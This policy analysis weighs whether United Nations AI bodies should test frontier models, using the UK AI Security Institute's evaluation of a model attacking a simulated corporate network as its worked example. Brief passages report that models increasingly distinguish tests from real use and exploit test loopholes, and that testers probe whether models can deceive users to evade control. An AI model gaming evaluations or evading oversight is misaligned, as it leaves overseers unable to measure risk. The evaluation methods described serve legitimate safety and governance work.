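# Giving United Nations AI bodies their own capacity to test frontier models

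## What it means for a UN body to test AI models

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on the technology. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, first held in Geneva in July 2026. The Panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory, according to UN News (2026). Neither body runs a laboratory, and no part of the UN appears to have a mandate to test the most advanced AI models. Some governments test these models through national institutes, and the companies that build them also test them.

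A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) sets no fixed threshold of model size or of compute, the hardware and machine time that go into training. Its definition also includes specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on them. A testing body's mandate has to define which models it covers. A fixed threshold would soon be out of date, while a definition by capability leaves someone to decide, model by model, what counts.

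An evaluation, or test, is a structured check of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 it set Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, to attack a simulated company network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results and shows how such testing is done.

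Testing begins with choosing a risk. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, describes how the institute's staff trace a path from something a model can do, such as writing code well, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The institute calls this risk modelling. Without it, nobody can say what danger a high test score indicates. Risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about likely attackers and their methods, which a national government may hold but an international body may not.

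Next, someone has to build a task that stands in for the harm. The institute already had a stock of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute's staff estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

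The evaluators then need the model itself, which only the developer can supply before release. Testing a model that refuses every request to attack a network reveals little about what it could do once somebody gets round the refusals, so the institute asks for versions that do not refuse. Because time is short at this stage, the institute designs and reviews its experiments and outlines the report before the model arrives. Its quickest automated tests take one to two weeks from start to report, and its deepest investigations take several weeks.

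Getting a model to show its full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, takes specialized skill. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, let it produce several answers and keep the best, or wrap it in software that feeds results back to it for another try. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same task can therefore get quite different results, and the less skilled one will report the model as safer than it is. Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the tasks they later use for the test, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. In the network attack, it allowed up to 100 million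 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit.

The evaluators repeat the run because the same model acts differently each time it attempts the same task. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. A single attempt would probably have failed, and an evaluator who stopped there might have reported that the model could not carry out the attack. A reliable result needs repeated runs, and the number an evaluator can do depends partly on its budget.

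Grading this test is fairly simple because evaluators can count the steps each attempt completed. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Partial credit is useful because it shows how close a model is to success before it succeeds. Open-ended questions, such as those on chemistry or biology, are harder to mark. For these, experts write a marking scheme, a language model applies it, and the institute calibrates the model's marking against scores from human experts.

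The result is more limited than the headline, because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a foothold in the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

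Test results have also become harder to interpret because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore escape notice before release. The AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe, and nothing in the later results suggests that it has matured enough since. A UN body could test models and publish its findings, but it would have no sound basis for certifying the models as safe.

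### Why the version tested matters

Developers keep training and adjusting a model under the same name, and each saved version, or checkpoint, can have different abilities. After its first report, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May 2026 the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this checkpoint took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

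The difference misled some observers. GPT-5.5, a model from the US company OpenAI, completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first result for Mythos Preview, so they concluded that the two models were about equal. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, traces part of the dispute to the two versions. Epoch AI found that an early internal checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but that the version Anthropic gave to its partner organisations on 7 April was much stronger. It attributes the success on Cooling Tower to the stronger version. If that is right, the first public result from one of the best-equipped government testers in the world was for a weaker model than the one partners already had.

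A UN body would have to know which version of a model it had, whether the developer meant to release that version, and whether the body would get the next one. It could not learn this from a single visit to the developer or from a yearly report.

### Four functions under one word

A call for the UN to "test AI" can refer to any of four jobs, and they need very different institutions.

A UN body can summarise evidence that others have produced, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) does. The Panel documents evidence, agreement, disagreement and gaps in knowledge, and does not prescribe policy. To show how fast capabilities had risen, it charted Epoch AI's data on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. This work requires wide reading and good judgement and can be done without running a model, but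 it is limited to what others have chosen to measure and publish.

Training officials and researchers is another job. A trained regulator can read an evaluation report and question a developer's claims, and a trained university group can evaluate models in its own language. The Panel suggests technical secondments for regulators and new national and regional institutes. Such a programme produces skilled people and may use models in the classroom, but it need not produce any findings about a frontier model.

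Testing models oneself means producing new measurements with one's own staff, on tasks one has chosen, and answering for the result.

Verification means checking whether a state or company is keeping a commitment. Suppose a developer promises not to sell a model with strong attack skills until it has working safeguards. An evaluation can establish that the model has those skills, but not that the model on sale is the one the evaluators saw, that the safeguards stay on for every customer, or that the company has no undisclosed second model. A body needs records to check those things, along with the right to ask for them and sometimes the right to inspect premises. The World Internet Conference lists coordinating evaluations and coordinating verification as separate tasks. The AI Security Institute uses the term differently, describing evaluations as "verification" of companies' claims about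 capability and safety, which requires measurement but no commitment.

The boundaries are unclear in practice. For example, a panel of experts might buy access to a publicly sold model and run a published benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on it, which may or may not count as testing.

Rerunning a published benchmark arguably doesn't count as testing a model. The Panel has not chosen a risk or built a task, and it sees the model only after release, with the safeguards on. The Panel itself cautions that if a benchmark's answers have circulated online, the model may have memorised them in training. If the best models already score near the maximum, the rerun cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Epoch AI adds that scores can stop rising well below 100%, because some of a benchmark's questions are faulty.

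Still, the rerun is testing under the definition above. The panel would have made a new measurement, which could catch a developer that had overstated a score. The AI Security Institute does something similar when it periodically runs its test suites on publicly available models to get a baseline for comparing new ones. Epoch AI's own study of Mythos Preview, by contrast, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using scores taken from other organisations' reports and in places read off published charts. However sophisticated its statistics, the study is a summary, because the index depends on how the original testers ran their tests.

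The rerun is a form of testing, but a weak one, and a body that could do only this would add little to what any competent university group can do. Testing becomes stronger as the panel keeps its questions private, puts effort into elicitation, and gets models before release or with the safeguards off. Calls for a UN testing capacity are worth debating only if they mean something closer to this stronger kind of testing.

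### How UN bodies get mandates and money

Before a UN body can take up testing, it needs funds and a mandate, which is a formal decision by governments that sets its tasks.

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, can create a body by resolution, as it did when it created the Panel through resolution 79/325. Such a resolution organises the UN's own work but does not oblige a company to hand over a model. In general, it can only recommend that a government make the company do so. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that member states may propose a resolution at any time, and that the formal opportunity to review the Panel and the Dialogue will come in 2027 or 2028.

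Agreeing on the text of a resolution is harder than proposing it. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, recounts that when governments set up the Panel, they were unwilling to entrust support for it to the UN's own technology office and turned to a working group of several UN agencies. They also could not agree on a full set of operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. The Panel writes reports, whereas a resolution on testing would have to deal with whose models are tested, for which risks, and who sees the results.

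The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General. It carries out the Assembly's decisions and could house a laboratory if the Assembly asked for one and paid for it. Specialised agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or UNESCO, are more independent of the Assembly. Each has its own founding treaty, members, governing body and budget, so the ITU's members could in principle give it testing work without waiting for the Assembly. An independent treaty organisation also has its own treaty and cooperates with the UN by agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the example cited most often in debates about AI. A treaty can give inspectors legal rights that a resolution cannot, but it takes a long time to negotiate and binds only the states that join.

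UN bodies are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory shares that member states pay on a scale based mainly on national income. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations or companies, often for a purpose the donor specifies. Assessed funding is steadier, although states sometimes pay late and the membership has to agree on the budget first. Voluntary funding can arrive sooner but can also stop suddenly. It poses a particular problem for a testing body, because the richest donors would include the companies whose models it tested and the governments that host those companies.

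Whatever the body's legal form, its mandate has to let staff begin testing at once, without asking member states to approve each test. A developer may offer a model only a few weeks before release, and approval would nearly always come too late.

### What the capacity would require, and why anyone wants it

A UN body can test frontier models only if it has a mandate, compute, engineers and access to the models. The network attack shows why it would need all four. UK AISI could run that test because a government had given it the job, it could pay for ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each, it employed people who could build a convincing network and get the best out of a model inside it, and Anthropic gave it access to the model. It could not have produced the result if any of these had been missing. A rich laboratory without access can test only models already on sale, and a body with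 access but no engineers has to let the developer run the test, which defeats much of the purpose. Even rerunning a public benchmark, a weak form of testing, takes a little of each. Stronger tests require more of each and make the body more dependent on other people's consent to get it.

The first argument for this capacity is independence from developers. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, with no outside check. The Panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine. An outside tester has no product to sell and can choose to examine risks that the developer would rather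 avoid.

A UN body that tests AI models would have to show that it is independent of member states as well as companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel has left open how its independence "is understood, secured and demonstrated". A testing laboratory would face the same challenge more acutely, because US and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models and nearly every finding would embarrass or please one of two powerful member states.

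The other reason is to serve states that have no institute of their own. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. It warns against using the sample to judge any individual country or those outside it. Still, its findings match the Panel's and suggest that setting up an AI office is much easier than staffing it with people who can test models.

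For these states, the choice of what to test matters as much as the results. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses AI, local languages and mobile-money platforms. UK AISI has said that it favours areas where government has special expertise, such as national security. That is a sensible priority for a British institute, but it makes UK AISI unlikely to test models for mobile-money scams.

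One objection to a UN laboratory is that it would duplicate the work of the national institutes, which already cooperate. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a network of governments, founded in November 2024 and including Australia and Canada, that now concentrates on the science of evaluation. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that countries should do whatever they can at national level. She thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as sharing information about AI incidents.

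One reply is that measurement benefits from repetition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomes more evaluators because it thinks approaching the problem from several angles improves the science, and the confusion over Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on one tester's version of one model. But this argument for more testers doesn't explain why the next one should belong to the UN. The objection is therefore strongest against a UN laboratory that would repeat the network attack on a model that AISI already has. It is much weaker against a laboratory that would run tests no institute has built, or test on behalf of governments no institute serves. Even then, a sceptic can answer that the existing institutes could build the missing tests and share the results with everyone, at far lower cost than a new laboratory.

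## What the UN Advisory Body proposed in 2024

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General asked a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to spend a year working out how countries should govern AI together. According to the United Nations, the group's 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report represents a majority consensus, so individual members may disagree with parts of it.

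The group's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. It decided against an agency for the time being and recommended seven smaller steps:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, with companies and civil society taking part;
- an exchange for technical standards;
- a network of centres that build skills and share equipment, called the capacity-development network;
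- a global AI fund;
- a framework for the data that developers use to train AI;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

None of these proposals would have had the UN test frontier models. But several touch on testing, and the network and the fund would have supplied some of what a tester needs, including compute and trained people.

### From the interim report to the final one

The UN AI Advisory Body had published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023. It proposed no institutions but listed seven functions that one institution or a network of them could carry out, starting with regular assessments of where AI is heading. The others included common safety standards, shared access to compute, monitoring of risks, coordination of emergency responses, and compliance with agreed norms. In a press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) described these as tasks for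 "a potential institution on AI governance". In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, a reviewer for Tech Policy Press asked whether the UN should build new institutions for the work or rely on existing ones.

The final report repeats the seven functions in a chart, ordered from the softest to the "hardest". The entry for the fourth function includes "cross-border model training and testing". This is the nearest the report comes to making model testing an international task, but the chart does not specify who would do the testing or on whose models. None of the seven recommendations uses the phrase. The same entry also covers a liability regime and the development and use of AI. The Advisory Body probably had in mind developers who train and test their own models in several countries, rather than outsiders testing them.

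The Advisory Body left the harder functions, such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, out of its recommendations. After its interim report, it received more than 250 written submissions and held consultations in every region. Paragraph 50 summarises the reaction to these functions, which was that governments would first have to accept treaty obligations and that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution such powers over AI. Opinion was divided, and some respondents asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

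The point about treaties is strong for verification but much weaker for testing. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview without a treaty because the developer agreed to supply the model. The Advisory Body did not consider testing as a possible UN task separate from verification and enforcement, so its report contains no argument against a UN testing team specifically.

### The panel, the standards exchange and the office

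The scientific panel would collect and explain other people's findings in an annual report on capabilities and risks, quarterly digests and occasional reports on new dangers. The Advisory Body wrote in paragraph 96 that the panel "would not necessarily conduct its own research". In paragraph 89, it said the world needs impartial knowledge about AI partly because the companies with expensive laboratories know so much more than everyone else, which might seem a reason for the panel to test models itself.

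The word "necessarily" leaves the panel free to do research, but the practical arrangements in paragraph 99 make that unlikely. The panel would have 30 to 50 volunteer experts, who would meet online and perhaps twice a year in person, with a support team drawn from the AI office and UN agencies. Such a group can judge evidence, but it cannot set aside two weeks at short notice to examine a model just before its release. In paragraph 208, the Advisory Body goes a little further and suggests that the panel could commission research on whether AI has become dangerous enough to justify an agency. In principle the panel could pay a laboratory to run tests for this, though the Advisory Body attached no budget to the idea.

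The standards exchange has a more direct link to testing. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards that the main international standards organisations had adopted by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. Yet basic terms such as "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definition or method of measurement. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards "for measuring and evaluating AI systems", debate their quality and look for gaps. This would help testers because a common standard could, for instance, require every laboratory to state which version of a model it tested and how many attempts it allowed.

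A standard only describes how to run a test, and somebody else would have to run it. The Advisory Body ruled out the UN adding standards of its own (paragraph 117) and limited it, for the time being, to serving as "a forum for discussing and agreeing on standards" (paragraph 123). That role would carry some influence, since agreement on a method would affect what national institutes do. The Advisory Body added in the same paragraph that an eventual agency could use formal safety standards as a basis for monitoring and verification. Until then, the exchange might share tools that organisations use to check their own compliance (paragraph 122), which would leave developers assessing themselves.

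The policy dialogue and the data framework have little to do with testing. In the dialogue, governments would compare policies and could choose to tell one another about serious AI incidents. The framework would cover where training data comes from and how people may share it.

The AI office would have supported all of these bodies. The Advisory Body wanted it to be "light and agile", with some staff borrowed from other parts of the UN, and planned only what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. The office's proposed first-year tasks were mostly administrative, such as recruiting the panel, servicing the dialogue, designing the fund and drawing up a classification of risks. The task closest to testing was to make "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" an early topic for the policy dialogue. A risk threshold is the level of danger at which a developer has to take extra precautions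 or stop. Finding out whether a model has crossed one requires testing, which the office would have had no staff to do.

The report's most explicit passage on testing concerns military AI. In a box on security, the Advisory Body urged states to develop common understandings on "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" of such systems, but it wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses.

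### The capacity-development network

The network and the fund address a different concern, that most countries lack the people, compute and data to use AI. According to the Advisory Body, none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country. It admitted this is a rough measure, because most of those clusters do not have the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

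Recommendation 4 (paragraphs 145 to 155) would link training and research centres in a network and affiliate them with the UN. The Advisory Body hoped for at least one or two centres in each region. Existing projects, such as Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network, could help start the network, and universities and companies could join through the nearest centre. The AI office would find partners and connect them.

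The centres would train public officials to govern AI and offer online courses to students, researchers and entrepreneurs. Fellowships would place promising people at universities or technology companies. Researchers and social entrepreneurs would also get trainers, training data and compute for local projects that serve the public.

Paragraph 149 describes a network that "pools and brokers access to compute", so the UN would not have to buy the machines itself. A research team in a country without a suitable cluster could get time on one elsewhere. The Advisory Body reasoned that sharing would make better use of expensive machines, which often stand idle and soon become outdated. In paragraph 136 it acknowledged that sharing is difficult because clusters use different hardware and urgent work, such as weather forecasting, has to keep its priority.

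Someone training a model to spot crop disease can wait two weeks for a free slot, but the same wait could use up most of the time evaluators have for pre-deployment testing, when they examine a model before its developer releases it.

The network would also provide sandboxes, controlled settings where people can try out a system before relying on it. Financial and medical regulators in some countries already use them. The Advisory Body wanted people "to test potential AI solutions and learn by doing". A health ministry might, for example, try an AI assistant on old patient records before letting it into clinics. The ministry would be checking whether its own product works, which is different from evaluating a frontier model to find the worst that somebody else's product can do.

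The Advisory Body came closest to proposing a testing capacity for the network in paragraph 148, where it wrote that the network would have to build risk assessment and safety testing into its shared training infrastructure. This could mean that trainees learn how to test models, that the centres test the models trainees produce, or both. In any of these cases, the testers would mostly be learners working on their own models. Even so, learning to test a small model carefully teaches part of the skill needed to test a large one. In paragraph 154, the Advisory Body suggested research topics for the centres, naming private handling of data, ways to link different hardware and ways to combine models. It did not name evaluation, but the list was only illustrative, so a centre could have added it.

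The greatest obstacle is in paragraph 153, where the Advisory Body saw the network as a catalyst for national and regional efforts and not as "a concentrator of hardware, talent and data". It compared the idea to a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory. A distributed network makes sense for a programme meant to build skills in many countries, because a single large centre would draw the best people away from them. But testing frontier models, at least for dangerous capabilities, requires specialists who work together every day in one place, with computers ready when a model arrives and security that developers trust.

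Many centres would help with other tests. People in each region could write questions in their own languages and would know which frauds are common there. They could run those questions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and use. None of this requires a developer's permission or a central laboratory.

### The global AI fund

The fund in recommendation 5 would channel money to the network and finance other projects. In a box on financing, the Advisory Body put the amount needed at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. The money would cover talent, compute, data, model development and work across disciplines. The Advisory Body called the figures indicative and did not break them down, so they don't show how much it intended for testing.

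Even the higher figure was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023, but it was large compared with similar UN funds. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports UN work on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that governments set for 2030, had about 16 donors in 2023 and raised $57.7 million. The AI fund would have needed at least six times as much every year. The plan counted on contributions from companies, but they had given the Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 since 2017, according to the Advisory Body, which suggests they might not have given the AI fund much either.

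The Advisory Body gave examples of what the fund might pay for. The first was enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. Developers could also use the compute to adapt existing open models with local data, and would pay reasonable fees towards the running costs. The fund might also pay for high-quality data sets that companies had no commercial reason to make, and for research, including on "new governance assessments".

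Under paragraph 159, the fund would not guarantee compute that even the richest countries and companies have trouble getting. Its aim was to put "a floor under the AI divide". The cost of training shows why this aim was modest. According to the report, one company in the global South had recently spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model. At that price, $350 million would pay for five such runs a year, with nothing left over.

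The fund would support "benchmarking and testing tools", among other things. In paragraph 161 the Advisory Body also suggested a "governance stack" for security and safety testing, meaning a set of tools that developers could use together. The stack was meant to spread good practice and save small users from having to validate models themselves. For instance, a start-up that adapts an open model for clinics could run it through ready-made checks for security flaws and harmful advice.

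This would be a real help to a small developer with no safety staff, but it would be a weak way to examine frontier models, for much the same reasons that a published benchmark is.

In paragraph 158, the Advisory Body argued more broadly that giving more people access to "AI model development and testing infrastructure" would ease concerns about the power of a few technology companies. This is close to the argument for independent testing, but the infrastructure would let more people build and test their own models, not inspect the companies' models before release.

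The fund was also not designed to be independent of those companies. The Advisory Body wanted board members from governments, the private sector, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies, and it expected companies to donate services. This arrangement is reasonable for a development fund but not for a testing body.

Three days after the report came out, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building that would take the proposed fund into account, according to slides also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2024).

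### Why the Advisory Body put off an agency

The Advisory Body gave its main reasons in paragraph 181. Its consultations had convinced it that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Member states also showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. In paragraph 191 it added that large international institutions are difficult to build in practice and that nobody knew where the technology was heading. These are judgements about what was politically possible in 2024, and they do not show that an agency would fail if governments wanted one.

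A survey the UN conducted for the Advisory Body in May 2024 may help explain the body's priorities. Of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, 75% about the use of AI in armed conflict and 74% about inequality. They worried least about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, with fewer than half concerned or very concerned. Laboratory tests are of limited use against inequality or a government's decision to use AI in war, but are much more useful for finding out whether a system might act on its own.

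The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency for good. In paragraph 209 it listed functions that one could have:

- develop and promote standards and norms for AI safety;
- monitor systems that could threaten international peace and security or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
- receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse, and report serious breaches;
- verify compliance with international obligations;
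- coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents;
- promote cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

The list does not include testing models. A future agency would presumably need test results to monitor dangerous systems or investigate an incident, but it could get them from outside laboratories instead of running the tests itself.

Some of the institutions the Advisory Body drew lessons from rely largely on their member countries to check compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and its own staff and member states each carry out part of the auditing. An aircraft can therefore leave New York and land in Geneva without a new safety audit. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, has no founding treaty and relies on countries reviewing one another. The Advisory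 Body also drew on the IAEA, though it considered the comparison between AI and nuclear technology imperfect. It pointed out that aviation already has a well-established network of national regulators to apply the rules. In 2024, AI had only a few new institutes, mostly in rich countries, so an agency that relied on national testers would have had few to choose from.

The Advisory Body also suggested, in paragraph 207, three possible thresholds for starting work on an agency. The first was the prospect of someone developing AI systems that people cannot control or contain. The second was the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. The third was any sign of "superintelligence", usually taken to mean AI that far surpasses human abilities. The Advisory Body said superintelligence was not present in the systems of the time.

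The Advisory Body did not explain how anyone would know that AI had reached one of these thresholds. Evaluators were already working on whether people can control a system, which is partly an empirical question. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether models can evade human control, for example by deceiving their users or designers, responded to the Advisory Body's first report in *Interim Report* (2024). At least some of the expertise needed to look for early signs of the first threshold therefore existed while the Advisory Body was still at work.

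The Advisory Body said the decision on whether to create an agency should depend on signs of danger. It proposed that distinguished experts watch for these signs, that the panel commission research, and that governments share information about incidents. But it gave the UN no new means of measuring the signs, so the experts would depend on what developers and national institutes chose to tell them. The Advisory Body warned in paragraph 206 that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean acting too late. Its historical example also suggests that an international response can be slow, since almost a century passed between the first Hague Convention in 1899 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

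### Could the network and the fund have tested an unreleased model?

Suppose donors had given the fund the full $1 billion a year from January 2025, and the network had two working centres in every region. If a US developer were three weeks from releasing a new frontier model, could the UN test it first?

A lack of compute would probably not prevent the centres from testing frontier models. Their machines would be suited to small and medium-sized models, and the centres might have too few of them to run a frontier model in-house. But the developer could keep the model on its own servers and let the testers connect remotely. The testers would then need money for usage more than they needed chips, and the fund would have money. The time-sharing rules could hinder testing, though a well-funded centre could reserve machines for urgent work.

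Engineers would be harder to find. The Advisory Body's plan provides for trainers, fellows and trainees, but not for staff to build simulated networks for models to attack or to spend weeks eliciting a model's full capabilities. The fund's board could have chosen to pay for such jobs. Some fellows might have become good evaluators after a few years, perhaps by learning the work at the companies whose models they would later test.

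Testing a model's hacking skills fits poorly with the fund's purpose, which is to help people use AI "for the SDGs". A board member could argue for such a test under another, very broad item in recommendation 5, "governance, safety and interoperability solutions with global applicability". But a grant for one project would not create a standing mandate to test each new frontier model. Company representatives on the board could also have a say in whether the fund paid for tests of their own products.

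None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations requires developers to submit models before release or gives them a reason to do so. The Advisory Body did expect companies to contribute "models", training and compute at below-market prices, but a model with a market price is normally already on sale. UK AISI asks for versions that no longer refuse dangerous requests, which developers do not sell. Before handing one over, a developer would want to know exactly who could use it, and a loose network of universities, trainees and borrowed computers could not easily provide that assurance.

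The UN could still have asked developers to let it test their models. The AI office's duties would have included outreach to technology companies, and a developer might have agreed to a test, as Anthropic did with UK AISI. One strong centre with a dedicated grant and a few experienced evaluators could then have produced a useful result. But any developer could have refused, so testing would have depended on their goodwill.

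Testing a model after release would have been much easier. A centre in East Africa could have downloaded an open-weight model, or bought access to a commercial one, and checked whether its safeguards stopped someone from using it in Swahili to plan a mobile-money scam. Nothing in the Advisory Body's text rules this out, and a fully funded network could have done it soon after its centres opened.

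The Advisory Body's defenders can fairly object to judging the network and the fund by their ability to test frontier models, because the Advisory Body presented both as ways to share AI's benefits. It had found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and it worried as much about poor countries missing out on uses of AI as about misuse. A government that cannot get a working model in its own language has reason to want one more than a laboratory for studying American and Chinese models. Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body was also supposed to avoid duplicating existing work, and several governments had just set up their own institutes.

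This is a good defence of the network and the fund, whose limits follow from their purpose. It is less convincing for the panel and the postponed agency, which concern understanding and responding to risk. The Advisory Body wanted the panel to reduce the companies' advantage in information, yet it left the panel dependent on measurements from the companies and a few national institutes. It could have asked governments to consider a small testing team alongside the panel, which would not have needed an agency or a treaty. It did not explain why it left that option out.

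## What the UN has created since 2024

Governments took up the idea of a scientific panel within days of the Advisory Body's report. In September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology that included creating the panel. Negotiating the details took most of another year. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the resolution that set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. By November 2026, the UN also had a network of 27 centres for building AI skills, but the fund the Advisory Body wanted alongside it was still a proposal.

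### What the Panel is allowed to do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as issuing "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It issues these assessments in an annual report and, when it sees a need, in shorter thematic briefs.

Whether the Panel may test a model depends largely on the word "existing". If a developer claimed that its new chatbot refuses to help with mobile-money fraud in Swahili, the Panel could report the claim, cite a university study that found otherwise, or point out that nobody outside the company had checked. But writing two hundred Swahili prompts and running them on the chatbot would be new research, which is hard to reconcile with this wording. Rerunning a published benchmark is a less clear case, since checking a published figure is arguably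 a way of analysing it.

The Panel's account of its mandate does not mention commissioning tests from others. The Advisory Body had suggested that its panel might commission research, but a panel limited to existing research would struggle to do so. The Panel can get some of the same benefit at no cost by reporting that a test is missing. Once a university or a national institute runs the test and publishes the result, the Panel can use it. A member could also run the test in their own laboratory, because members serve in a personal capacity, though they would be helping to assess their own work.

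Governments could also widen the Panel's mandate. The Panel writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". A wider mandate is probably the easiest route to a testing role, because it needs no treaty or new organisation.

Until governments do that, it is unclear who would settle a dispute over the wording. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, points out in his article for CFR that the resolution did not specify how the Panel would set its rules and working methods. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides these matters. The AI Panel might be able to rerun a public benchmark without objection, but governments would be much more likely to challenge a testing programme that needed money or a developer's cooperation.

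The resolution also limits the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. The Panel takes this to exclude the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. The limit would complicate testing because both criminals and armies could use a model that can take over a company's network. The Panel can still cite tests of such capabilities, and its July 2026 report refers to a study of multi-step cyberattacks as an example of the newer kind of test. But a UN team that ran the attacks itself would have to persuade governments that it was measuring a civilian risk.

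### Members, staff and donors

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members for three years. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, with two each from the United States and China. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members took office in February 2026, first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. That is fast for a literature review by 40 people on several continents, and the schedule left little time for other work.

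The staff list at the back of the report indicates what the Panel can do in practice, and none of the roles on it involves building or running a test. The coordinator is Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Under him are three people for coordination, two for fundraising and logistics, three for communications and three for editing and drafting, plus nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as the ITU and UNESCO.

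Governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to Gill's office, but the office still coordinates the work. To protect the Panel's independence, the drafting staff answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for mandates because donors are giving less, and that some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others. A testing laboratory would be much more valuable to an agency than a secretariat, so several agencies would probably claim it.

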